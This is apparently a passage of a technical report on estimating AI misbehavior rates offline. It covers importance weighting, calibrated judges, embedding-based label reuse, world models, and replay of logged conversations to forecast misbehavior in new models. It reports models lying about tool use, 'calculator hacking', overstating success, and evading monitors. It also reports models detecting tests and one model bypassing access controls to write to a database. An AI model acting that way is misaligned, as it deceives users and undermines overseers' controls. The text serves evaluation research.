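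Sampling settings can also break overlap. Many products exclude the least likely tokens at each step, so some responses the target might write had no chance of appearing in the log. When a model reasons before it answers, the probability of the visible answer is also hard to compute, because it is a sum over every line of reasoning that could have led to that answer.

Even available probabilities may be wrong. *PipelineRL* (2025) explains that the model that wrote a response can differ from the one that scores it because of older weights, weights stored at lower precision, or different software. *LongCat-Next* (2026) describes cases where a token had a probability above 0.4 in the software that wrote the text and as little as 0.01 in the software used for training, while the other tokens in the same response differed by about 0.001 on average. One such token can change the importance weight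 of the whole response by a factor of 40.

### A test with 4,961 prompts

*Causal Judge Evaluation* tested whether weighting can work in spite of these problems. The researchers took first messages in English from Chatbot Arena and had five policies answer each one:

- The base policy, which served as the logging policy, was Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with an ordinary system prompt.
- The clone was the same model with the same prompt and a different random seed.
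- The premium policy was the larger Llama 3.1 405B.
- A fourth policy was the base model with a system prompt that told it to imagine parallel universes and pick the response that would most improve the user's life.
- The unhelpful policy had instructions to confuse and mislead the user.

GPT-5 scored every response for quality from 0 to 1, and the researchers treated these scores as the truth. They used GPT-4.1 nano, which is about 16 times cheaper, for routine scoring. They then tried to estimate each policy's average GPT-5 score from the GPT-4.1 nano scores and a limited number of GPT-5 scores. Of the original 5,000 prompts, 4,961 had usable probabilities for all policies.

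The test compared 13 estimators in 16,250 runs with different sample sizes and numbers of GPT-5 labels. This table shows seven of them. The typical error leaves out the unhelpful policy, while the ranking includes all five:

| Method | Pairs of policies ranked correctly | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Self-normalized weights | 38.3% | 0.160 |
| Calibrated weights | 47.1% | 0.025 |
| Doubly robust, raw weights | 78.3% | 0.046 |
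| Doubly robust, calibrated weights, adjusted for length | 94.1% | 0.026 |
| Fresh responses, raw judge scores | 90.9% | 0.083 |
| Fresh responses, calibrated judge | 91.8% | 0.022 |
| Fresh responses, calibrated judge, adjusted for length | 94.4% | 0.026 |

Weighting the log was no better than guessing, which would rank 50% of pairs correctly. Having each policy write fresh responses achieved most of the improvement in ranking, even with uncorrected scores. The doubly robust estimators also used fresh responses, and adding the weighted log to them did not improve the ranking.

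To calibrate the cheap judge, the researchers used the responses that GPT-5 had labeled to fit a curve that predicts the GPT-5 score from the cheap score and never falls as its input rises. The best version combined the cheap score with the response's length before fitting the curve, because judges often favor long answers. Calibration improved the ranking only a little, but it cut the typical error by more than two thirds. Without calibration, the 95% intervals never contained the true value. With calibration, intervals that included the uncertainty in the curve contained it about 95% of the time. Using all the prompts, with GPT-5 labels for only 5% of them, the method ranked 99% of pairs correctly and cost $4.05 instead of $55.

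The curve is less dependable when the mix of outcomes changes. In a separate test on 9,999 Arena preferences, the curve gave intervals about nine times narrower than the Rogan–Gladen correction did. But when wins made up 30% of the labeled examples and about 51% of the test set, the curve's estimate was off by 0.14, while the average bias of Rogan–Gladen stayed below 0.007. This matters for behavior rates because the models being compared may well show the behavior at different rates.

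### Why a large effective sample size did not help

Raw weights gave tiny effective sample sizes, and for the premium policy they spanned 130 orders of magnitude. The researchers therefore also calibrated the weights by replacing them with a smooth function of the judge's score, so responses with similar scores get similar weights.

| Target policy | Effective sample size, raw | Effective sample size, calibrated | Coverage |
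|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| Parallel-universe prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% |
| Premium | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% |
| Unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% |

The clone scored only 26.2%, though identical models should score 100%. Random errors of about 5% in each token's probability would be enough to cause this gap in a 500-token response.

For the other policies, calibration raised the effective sample size to over 80% without improving the ranking much. The effective sample size only measures how equal the weights are, and equal weights can't make up for a log that seldom contains responses typical of the target. Suppose the logging model flatters in 1% of responses and the target would in 20%. The flattering responses should get a weight of 20 and the others about 0.8. If smoothing limits all the weights to between 0.8 and 1.2, the effective sample size is at least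 96%, but the estimated flattery rate can't exceed 1.2%. The same effect probably explains why calibrated weights typically had a small error in the test. Nearly equal weights give roughly the base policy's average, which is close to the truth for policies of similar quality but useless for ranking them.

The researchers propose a separate measure, target-typicality coverage, which they compute as follows:

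1. Take responses that the target wrote and calculate how surprising each is to the target itself, as the average of −log probability per token.
2. Find the value that 90% of these responses stay below. Responses below it count as typical of the target.
3. Calculate the share of logged responses that also fall below it.

An identical model should score 90%. *Causal Judge Evaluation* advises against weighting when coverage is below 0.7, and only the clone met that threshold. The researchers chose it for detecting quality differences of about 0.02 with about 5,000 prompts, so it doesn't apply to every evaluation. For a behavior that occurs once in a thousand responses, 0.7 is probably far too low.

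They also derive a lower limit on the standard error of weighting:

$$\mathrm{SE} \;\ge\; \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} \cdot \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\beta}} \cdot \sqrt{1 + \chi^2}$$

In this formula, $\alpha$ is the share of the target's responses in the typical region (0.9), $\beta$ is the coverage, $\sigma$ is the smallest random noise in the outcome there, and $\chi^2$ measures how differently the two models distribute their responses within the region. Low coverage explains only part of the increase in error. For the premium policy, it multiplies the error by 0.9/√0.19, or about 2.1, but the reported total factor is 24. The parallel-universe prompt had much better coverage and a worse factor, 61. Most of the increase must therefore come from differences within the typical region, so coverage is better as a warning sign than as a full explanation. The limit also drops to zero if the text alone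 determines the outcome, as it does when a grader always gives the same label to the same response. Weighting still fails in that case because the weights vary so much.

More accurate probabilities would not make importance weighting reliable for long responses. In a simulation with exact weights, coverage fell from above 0.8 at 25 tokens to below 0.01 at 400 tokens for medium and large differences between the models. The error of the weighted estimate rose from about 0.02 to 0.5, while the error with fresh responses stayed near 0.01 at every length.

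### Auditing the judge for each model

Fresh responses remove the need for weights, but a judge calibrated on one model may still be wrong about another. *Causal Judge Evaluation* therefore includes an audit. For each target policy, the analyst obtains trusted labels for about 50 to 200 responses and tests whether

$$E_\pi[\,Y - f(S,x)\,] = 0$$

where *Y* is the trusted score and $f(S,x)$ is the calibrated judge's estimate. If the average difference is clearly not zero, the analyst recalibrates with labels from that policy or reports no absolute score for it.

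The curve fitted on the base policy passed the audit for the clone, the premium policy and the parallel-universe prompt. It failed for the unhelpful policy, with an average difference of −0.31, because the judge had greatly overrated responses designed to mislead. In a second experiment, on programming problems with automatic tests, GPT-4o mini failed the audit when it judged its own solutions, because it overestimated their pass rate by 6.5 percentage points.

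Passing the audit shows only that the errors roughly cancel on average. A judge could overrate flattering answers and underrate blunt ones and still pass. The audit is also weak for rare behaviors. If a model flatters in 1% of responses, 100 labels will contain about one case, so the analyst would also have to label flagged responses, as discussed earlier for grader errors.

### Matching responses by meaning

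Two models rarely write the same words but often say similar things. OTROPE, the method by Xiang and colleagues, uses this to reuse human labels from an older model. It needs responses from the new model, so it saves labeling and not generation. The steps are:

1. Collect human-labeled responses from the old model and unlabeled ones from the new model.
2. Have a cheap grader score both sets.
3. Compute an embedding of each prompt together with its response.
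4. Weight the labeled responses so that, as a group, they resemble the new model's responses as closely as possible.
5. Add the weighted average of the grader's errors to its average score for the new model:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \hat g(\tilde z_j) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\big[g^*(z_i) - \hat g(z_i)\big]$$

Here $\tilde z_j$ is one of the new model's *N* responses paired with its prompt, $z_i$ is one of the *n* labeled pairs, $\hat g$ is the grader's score, and $g^*$ is the human label. With equal weights, this would be prediction-powered inference.

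Step 4 uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another with the lowest total penalty, which here grows with the distance between embeddings. Because the weights are free to vary, the exact solution gives each new response's share of the weight to the nearest labeled response. A labeled response that is nearest to 3% of the new ones therefore gets a weight of 3%. In practice the researchers use a faster approximation that blurs these matches slightly.

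Suppose a grader is accurate on plain responses but misses some flattery in warm ones, so the flattery rate it reports for warm responses is 6 points too low. Warm responses make up 20% of the old model's output and 60% of the new model's. If the grader reports 8% for the new model, prediction-powered inference adds 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 points, whereas OTROPE should add 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 points, for a corrected rate of 11.6%.

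This mainly assumes that the old model's responses cover the region of embeddings where the new model's responses lie, and that the grader's error changes smoothly with the embedding. If the embedding captured the subject of a response but not its warmth, the second assumption would fail and the correction would stay near 1.2 points.

Xiang and colleagues tested the method on human preferences by estimating how often a target model's responses beat those of other models. These are the average errors, in percentage points, with a weighted combination of small models as the grader:

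| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weights alone | 41.4 | 27.2 | 27.3 |
| Doubly robust | 8.8 | 6.5 | 12.5 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 8.6 | 7.5 | 13.9 |
| OTROPE | 4.9 | 1.0 | 10.3 |

The token probabilities were unavailable, so the first two methods used weights estimated by a classifier. OTROPE had the smallest error throughout, but the result for Claude varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 7.7 points.

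The method is also more sensitive to the choice of embedding than the researchers' description of it as "reasonably robust" suggests. Replacing the neural embedding with simple word counts cut the error for GPT-4 from 4.9 to 1.3 points, but with majority voting among the graders it raised the error from 2.9 to 11.4 points. An analyst who doesn't know the true answer cannot tell which combination to trust.

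More labels may reduce the error only slowly, because one part of the error bound shrinks as $n^{-1/d_0}$, where $d_0$ is the number of dimensions along which the responses effectively vary. With 10 dimensions, halving that part takes 1,024 times as many labels. Errors of 1 to 10 percentage points may be acceptable for a win rate near 50%, but they would be too large for measuring a behavior rate of 1%. The method also covers only single responses, not whole conversations.

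### Logged human rankings

An earlier paper, *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024), made the problem manageable by assuming that each prompt has only *L* candidate responses. The logging model picks an ordered list of *K* of them, and a person ranks that list. The goal is to estimate how often the target model's first choice would also be the person's favorite.

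Ordinary importance weighting uses the probability of the exact ordered list. Bhargava and colleagues weight by the probability of the set instead, ignoring the order:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, q_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{P_{\text{target}}(S_i)}{P_{\text{log}}(S_i)}$$

$S_i$ is the set of responses that the person saw for prompt *i*, and $w_i$ is the set's probability under the target model divided by its probability under the logging model. $q_i$ is the target's probability of choosing the person's favorite from that set. If the target gives the two responses in a set probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and the person prefers the first, $q_i$ is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. Seven candidates form 5,040 ordered lists but only one set of seven, so when people rank all the candidates, every weight is 1.

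This assumes that the order in which people see the responses doesn't affect their preferences. That assumption failed in Copilot Arena, where programmers chose the top completion 86% of the time.

Bhargava and colleagues tried the estimators on 500 prompts with seven responses each, using Microsoft's Phi-3 as the logging model and mixtures of Phi-3 and Llama 3 as targets. Weighting by sets had the smallest error when lists contained more than two responses, and ordinary weighting had the largest at every list length. With two responses, a simple prediction model did well because most preferences were close to even, so a constant guess of 50% was hard to beat. Various popular models had written the seven responses, so the test measured how Phi-3 and Llama 3 would choose among existing texts, which may differ from the texts they would write themselves.

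### Simulating an agent's environment

Because an agent's actions change what it sees next, evaluating one offline may require a world model, a learned simulator that predicts how the environment responds. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, 2026) trained a world model on one agent's logs, then let a different agent act inside it. In a simulated web shop, for example, the agent reads a page and chooses a click, the simulator produces the next page, and this repeats until the task ends. Another component predicts the reward, which is averaged over many simulated episodes to give the estimate.

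The simulator represents each page as a list of numbers and generates it by diffusion, which starts with random noise and removes it in stages. This produces the whole page at once instead of token by token. The simulator also steers each page to fit the target agent's likely later actions. This is questionable in theory, since a real shop returns the same page for a given click no matter which agent clicked. But in a single run on the shopping task, removing the steering lowered the rank correlation with the true results from 0.90 to 0.30.

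Importance weighting performed very poorly in these tests, where likelihood ratios spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. For most comparisons, Liu and colleagues created five versions of an agent by replacing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions with random ones, then checked whether each method ranked the versions correctly. Over six comparisons, the world model's rank correlation averaged 0.82 and ranged from 0.67 to 0.90. The average was 0.48 for self-normalized weighting, the best of the older methods, and −0.61 for ordinary importance weighting.

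With five versions per comparison, these correlations are very uncertain. The lowest, 0.67, has an interval from −0.91 to 1.00. Ranking agents by how randomly they act is also easier than ranking two competent agents. The one larger comparison, with ten versions drawn from two differently trained agents, gave a correlation of 0.81 (interval 0.23 to 1.00).

The method assumes that the simulator stays accurate in situations the logging agent rarely reached. It also needs access to the target's internal representations, which rules out closed models. To detect lies about tool use, the analyst would need readable tool results to compare with the agent's claims, but this simulator produces only numbers. Liu and colleagues also note that rank correlation measures how well the method orders agents, not how accurate its estimated values are. They suggest ranking agents in the simulator, then running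 live tests only on the highest-ranked ones or those hardest to tell apart.

### Where weighting still works

Weighting whole responses remains reasonable when the models are nearly identical. *Causal Judge Evaluation* suggests an effective sample size of at least 30% of the log. By the log-normal formula, this limits the variance of the log weight to 1.2, so for 500-token responses, each token's probability can differ by only about 5% between the models. A small further round of training or a change in numerical precision might keep the models close enough. A new system prompt may not, since the parallel-universe prompt reduced the effective sample size to 0.6% although the underlying model was the same.

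Importance weighting can handle larger differences between models when outputs are short. With the variance of 0.02 per token from the earlier example, responses of up to about 60 tokens would keep the effective sample size at 30% or more of the logged responses. The method is therefore well suited to a one-word verdict on whether a message is safe, but not to a page of advice.

The third case is a choice among a small set of actions, such as which tool to call. The analyst adds up the probabilities of all the texts that lead to the same action and weights by the action alone, much as the Bing researchers weighted by the displayed ads instead of the exact random number. This is valid only if the outcome depends on the action and not on the wording. It can estimate how often searches would succeed under a new rule for when to search, if the queries stay the same, but not how often a new model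 would misreport the results.

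## Replaying real conversations through another model

A log seldom contains the long responses that a new model would write, so in replay the new model answers the recorded contexts itself. OpenAI has tested replay on a large scale to forecast how often a new model will misbehave, and published the method in June 2026 under the name Deployment Simulation.

### The procedure

Williams and colleagues describe five steps for a candidate model X that is about to follow a deployed model Y:

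1. Draw user messages at random from Y's recent traffic, and keep each conversation up to and including the drawn message.
2. Have X write the next response in an environment as close to the real product as possible.
3. Search these responses automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has tracked before.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind, old or new, and measure how often it flags X's responses. This rate is the forecast.
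5. After the release, run the same graders on X's real traffic and compare the rates.

In the X → Y notation from the opening section, 5.4 → 5.2 means that GPT-5.4 answers prefixes from GPT-5.2's conversations. The rate $r_c(5.4 \to 5.2)$ is the forecast of $r_c(5.4)$, the rate of behavior *c* once GPT-5.4 is in use. A model can also replay its own traffic, as in 5.4 → 5.4, to test the replay software. The forecast is a rate per response because the first step samples messages rather than conversations or users.

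The tests used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. They left out business customers, the API, the coding tool Codex, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. GPT-5 graded the last response in each conversation for 20 behaviors, from hate speech to lying about tools. The same grader produced both the forecasts and the later rates, so a good match shows that replay predicted what the grader would flag, even if it flags too much or too little.

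### How good the forecasts were

The simplest forecast is whether a behavior will become more or less common. OpenAI already had a test for this, Challenging Prompts, made up of real user messages that led earlier models to misbehave. It covers nine kinds of disallowed content, which gives 27 rates over three releases. Of these, 13 changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of those changes, and Challenging Prompts 7.

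Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change each time. Replay got all three right, but from very little evidence. Its forecasts for extremism were between 0.7 and 1.9 per 100,000 responses. If each replay covered about 200,000 conversations, as the size of the logs suggests, each predicted change amounted to about one flagged response. Excluding extremism, replay was right on 9 of 10 changes and Challenging Prompts on 7. For the 14 smaller changes, replay was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times, little better than chance.

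Forecasting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so a behavior with a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically get a forecast of about 15 or 6.7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. Forecasts and outcomes had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but the rates ranged from about 1 to over 300 per 100,000, and any method that can tell common behaviors from rare ones will have a high correlation over such a range.

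A more demanding comparison is with the assumption that nothing changes, so that GPT-5.4 misbehaves exactly as often as GPT-5.2 did. Here are six of the 20 behaviors, in flagged responses per 100,000:

| Behavior | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
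| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay predicted the tripling of lies about tools almost exactly. It also predicted that calculator hacking, in which the model uses the browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web, would nearly disappear. Calculator hacking tripled instead, so the forecast was 21 times too low. Replay was more accurate than assuming the rate would stay the same for 11 of the 20 behaviors. These included 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, but only 3 of the 9 whose rate changed less. This is what one would expect from a noisy forecast, since assuming no change is nearly right when rates change little.

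To score all 20 behaviors together, Williams and colleagues used the average negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the forecast makes the outcome less surprising:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\big[K \log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\big]$$

Here *p* is the forecast and *K* is the number of flagged responses among *N*. Replay's mean score was slightly worse than that of the unchanged rates. This score depends heavily on common behaviors. Fabricated facts moved the total more than four times as much as all 11 kinds of disallowed content combined. Replay would have scored better than the unchanged rates if fabricated facts were excluded, while excluding lying about tools instead would have widened its deficit. "No overall gain" is the correct result of the planned test, but a fragile summary of 20 quite different forecasts.

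### A preregistration that changed twice

The GPT-5.4 forecasts are more credible than the others because the researchers publicly registered them, along with the tests they would run. They filed the first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release, and filed new ones on April 20 after making the replay environment more realistic. GPT-5.4 was already in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21.

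After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes that had both favored replay. A programming error had made the rates estimated from Challenging Prompts worse than they should have been, and a copying error in the baseline had listed GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

| Stage | Closer than unchanged rates | *p* | Closer than Challenging Prompts | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
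| Forecasts of March 6 | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of April 20 | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After the corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The *p*-values come from a sign-flip test. If two methods were equally good, each behavior's difference in score would be equally likely to favor either. Nine behaviors allow 512 combinations of signs, and 24 of them favor replay at least as much as the corrected result does, so *p* = 24/512 = 0.047. Williams and colleagues say this value should not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The only forecasts made before the release did not significantly beat either baseline. The large changes across several releases are stronger evidence for replay, but the team analyzed most of them in retrospect.

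The team also predicted in its registration that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behavior in more than about 3 of 100,000 responses. A behavior at that rate would appear 20 times on average in 700,000 responses, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. The team's automated search found nothing new, and the team assumed that it would find any behavior that appeared at least 10 times. Little evidence supports this assumption so far. In retrospect, the search would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it, but that was only one behavior, and a fairly common one.

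### Splitting the error

A forecast can be wrong because the replay environment differs from the product, or because the new model's users send different conversations. Williams and colleagues separated the two causes for GPT-5.4 with three comparisons:

- Environment error compares 5.4 → 5.4 with GPT-5.4's real rate. The model and the source of the prefixes are the same, so only the environment differs.
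- Prefix error compares 5.4 → 5.2 with 5.4 → 5.4. The model and the environment are the same, and only the prefixes differ.
- Full error compares 5.4 → 5.2 with GPT-5.4's real rate.

As ratios, the first two multiply to give the third:

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}$$

They can also cancel. If the replay software halved a rate and the older prefixes doubled it, the forecast would look perfect.

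The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The older prefixes can therefore explain at most a factor of 2.5 of the 21-fold error for calculator hacking, which leaves at least a factor of 8 for the environment. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated responses with different software from the live product, and they have since changed this. This mismatch is easier to fix than a change in what users ask.

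The prefix result is reassuring only for releases like this one, where GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar products released a few months apart. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming the same for a model with very different abilities. They drew prefixes from a long stretch of past traffic, but suggest that using only the most recent ones may have been better because rates varied so much within each deployment.

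### Whether the model can tell

The model is also less likely to recognize a test and behave differently when given real prefixes than when given invented test questions. Williams and colleagues measured this for GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model classified each conversation as real use or an evaluation. One monitor searched the model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and another searched for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how people oversee or grade the model.

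| Measure | Real use | Replay | Tests for scheming | SWE-Bench (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as an evaluation | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.80% | 0% |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.87% | 29.06% |

Replayed conversations were far closer to real use than to any of the tests. The classifier seemed to rely on obvious cues such as exam-style questions. Many of its mistakes on real traffic involved users who were trying out the model or doing schoolwork.

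Two of the rates were somewhat lower in replay than in real use. A reply under the forum version of Williams and colleagues' paper suggests that this may be because models tend to mention evaluations when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, which may happen less in replay. If so, the lower rates reflect a slightly unrealistic replay environment. The classifier also assessed whether a conversation looked like a test, which is different from distinguishing replay from real use. A model with information about replay could use other clues to detect it, such as a conversation dated before the model's own release.

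Recognizing a test does not always make a model behave better. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared agents in safety tests with the same agents in similar real situations, where they met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's purpose improved its behavior substantially, while giving it a false purpose made its behavior worse. The models may therefore have failed partly because they misunderstood what the tests were for. A rate measured in invented tests can be too high as well as too low, and knowing how often the model notices a test is not enough to correct the rate.

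### Simulating the tools

In ordinary chat, the stored context contains nearly everything the model needs. An agent that edits code also depends on files, servers and websites that have changed since the original conversation. Connecting an untested model to the live versions would be risky, because it could cause the very damage that the evaluation is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model play the part of the tools, making up the result of each command. It could draw on four sources:

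- the original conversation, so that an identical command could get an identical result, including any failure
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands that needed no outside access
- a searchable database of commands and results from other conversations
- read-only access to network services

They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, GPT-5.5 redid the last turn, and another copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. A judge, also based on GPT-5.4, then saw the real and the simulated version in random order and had to pick the real one. Without the extra sources, it mistook the simulation for the real version 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

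This is a large improvement, but the judge may have been easy to fool. The two versions came from different models, so a perfect judge could have told them apart by style without noticing anything about the tools. Comparing misbehavior rates is a more direct check. When GPT-5.4 redid its own tasks, its rates were just about within the margin of error of the real ones. The original conversation also helps the simulator less when the new model takes a very different path, which is most likely for new behaviors.

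OpenAI used replay again for GPT-5.6, on ChatGPT and internal traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a replay of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. In one flagged case, a user asked for fake users in a test workspace. When the normal route rejected the request, Astra bypassed the access controls and created the memberships directly in the database.

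Part of the improvement could come from monitors missing more of Astra's misbehavior. The same document reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal misbehavior in its reasoning, and that monitors detect less of it even when they can see everything the model does. If the monitors caught 90% of Sol's serious cases and 70% of Astra's, half as many flags for Astra would mean 64% as many actual cases. Models can also notice signs that tools are simulated. When the UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult security tasks with tools simulated by language models, Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be fake, and sometimes correctly identified errors in the simulation.

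### Public conversations for outside auditors

Outside researchers have no access to OpenAI's logs, but they can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each regenerate the last response in 100,000 conversations. The resulting estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private traffic. The WildChat estimates were right about which of two models misbehaved less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

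That is better than one might expect from prefixes two or three years old. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. For 95% of the forecasts, the error was smaller than about 11-fold, so an outsider can tell a common failure from a rare one, but a predicted doubling is only weak evidence of a real one. Replaying WildChat conversations also elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, although none of the old conversations contained it, so replay can find failures that are absent from the prefixes.

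Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either, and OpenAI's graders use it to judge whether a model deceived someone. In Sheahan and Carroll's data, hiding this reasoning raised the average error for misaligned behavior from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The error for concealed uncertainty grew much more, about threefold, presumably because it is hard to tell from the response alone that the model had doubts. The comparison with real rates also used OpenAI's full safety software, which outsiders using the API may not get.

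WildChat is much weaker for behavior that involves tools or long tasks. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviors most connected with agents, such as lying about tools or promising to work in the background. This figure can't be on the same scale as the 3.6-fold average, which includes those six, because an error factor is never below 1 and a 37-fold difference would have pushed the average far higher. The weakness looks real, but its size depends on how one averages a few extreme errors.

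Public records of agents at work could fill the gap. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions, partly from the public dataset SWE-chat. Around 2% contained serious cases of overstated success, and a similar share contained serious cases of evading monitors. Zhang did not replay the sessions, which would also require the code as it stood at each point.

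Because WildChat is public, researchers can use it to compare different companies' models, which is hard to do with private logs. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 to judge which responses were misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented conversations, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. This is surprising because Petri tests for serious misconduct such as deception and resisting oversight, while WildChat contains mostly ordinary requests. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that WildChat may pick up a general tendency that also governs serious cases, or that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults such as made-up facts and badly judged refusals.

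They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI models. A second judge, OpenAI's o3, reversed only 5 of the 105 pairs, but it could easily share that preference. No real rates were available for the other developers' models, so the ranking has less support than the forecasts for OpenAI's models.

### What a fixed prefix leaves out

Replay holds the conversation fixed up to the point where the new model answers. It therefore misses any effect that the model would have had on the user's earlier messages. Take two models that flatter equally often in the same situation, in 10% of emotional turns and 1% of all others. With model B, 20% of turns are emotional. Model A asks more personal questions and draws the same users into emotional talk in 40% of turns. Their rates in use are:

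- Model A: 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 1% = 4.6%
- Model B: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%

On B's prefixes, both models flatter in 2.8% of responses, and on A's prefixes both flatter in 4.6%. Replay finds no difference whichever log the analyst uses, and for the next response that is the right answer. But a person who talks to A will meet flattery more than one and a half times as often. With a perfect replay environment, the difference in use splits in two, much as the raw gap did in the opening section:

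$$r(A) - r(B) = \big[r(A \to B) - r(B)\big] + \big[r(A) - r(A \to B)\big]$$

Replay on B's prefixes measures the first bracket, which is zero here. The second bracket is 1.8 points and comes entirely from the change in the conversations. The users are the same in this example, so A caused the whole change. In real logs, the second bracket also includes the effects of new users, new features and the time of year. It is the same quantity as the prefix error for GPT-5.4, expressed as a difference instead of a ratio.

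That error was at most 2.5-fold, which limits the combined effect of all these causes but not the effect of each one, because they may have partly offset each other. Emotional reliance could plausibly build up over a conversation, and its forecast was three times too low. But the prefixes can't explain all of that error, so the environment must have contributed too.

An analyst can look for such an effect by comparing the contexts. If both models receive a similar share of emotional first messages but the shares diverge by the fifth message, the models may be steering the conversations. They may also be losing different users, as when people who want emotional support leave a cold model after one response.

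### Histories that another model wrote

The old model also wrote the assistant's side of the prefix, so the new model continues a conversation in the old model's style, which can make it behave more like the old model. The two models from the discussion of blended conversations show how large this effect could be. Model A flatters in 2% of responses after an ordinary response and 22% after a flattering one, while model B does so in 12% and 52%. When each model continues its own conversations, the rates settle at 2.5% for A and 20% for B.

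If A replaces B, replay runs A on histories where the last response was flattering 20% of the time. The forecast is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 22% = 6%, more than twice A's eventual rate. If B replaces A, the forecast is 13%, well below the 20% that users would get. Both forecasts get the direction right but understate the change. Replay is therefore least reliable when a new model is much worse than the old one, because the prefixes still contain the old model's good behavior. This is also when a developer would most like to trust it.

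The simplest remedy is to report first responses separately, as in an A/B test, though here too they can't show how flattery builds up. Another option is to group the longer prefixes by whether the old model had already misbehaved. If A flatters 2% of the time when B hadn't already flattered and 22% when it had, the analyst can see that the 6% forecast depends heavily on how often B flattered.

### Simulated users

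The old model's influence would fade if the new model wrote more than one response. In the example, A's rate falls from 6% on the first replayed turn to 3.2% on the second and 2.6% on the third, while B's rises from 13% to 17.2% and then 18.9%. However, the user's real messages no longer fit after the first response, because they reply to what the old model wrote, so another language model has to write the user's side.

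Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found that it didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts. One reason may be that environment errors were much larger than prefix errors, so the extra turns had little to fix. Later turns may still matter for a behavior like flattery, or for a new model that differs more from the old one.

A simulated user has to react to the model as real people would, and small errors matter. In the example of emotional talk, a simulator that turned to emotional topics 5 percentage points too often would add 0.45 points to the flattery rate, a quarter of the real difference between the models. A simulator that learned from B's logs how people usually continue might keep the emotional share near 20% whatever A asked, and so miss the difference entirely.

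Analysts can test for this with models whose real traffic they already have:

1. Start from real first messages and let a deployed model talk to simulated users.
2. Compare the simulated conversations with that model's real ones in length, topics, pushback and behavior rate.
3. Repeat this for a second deployed model.
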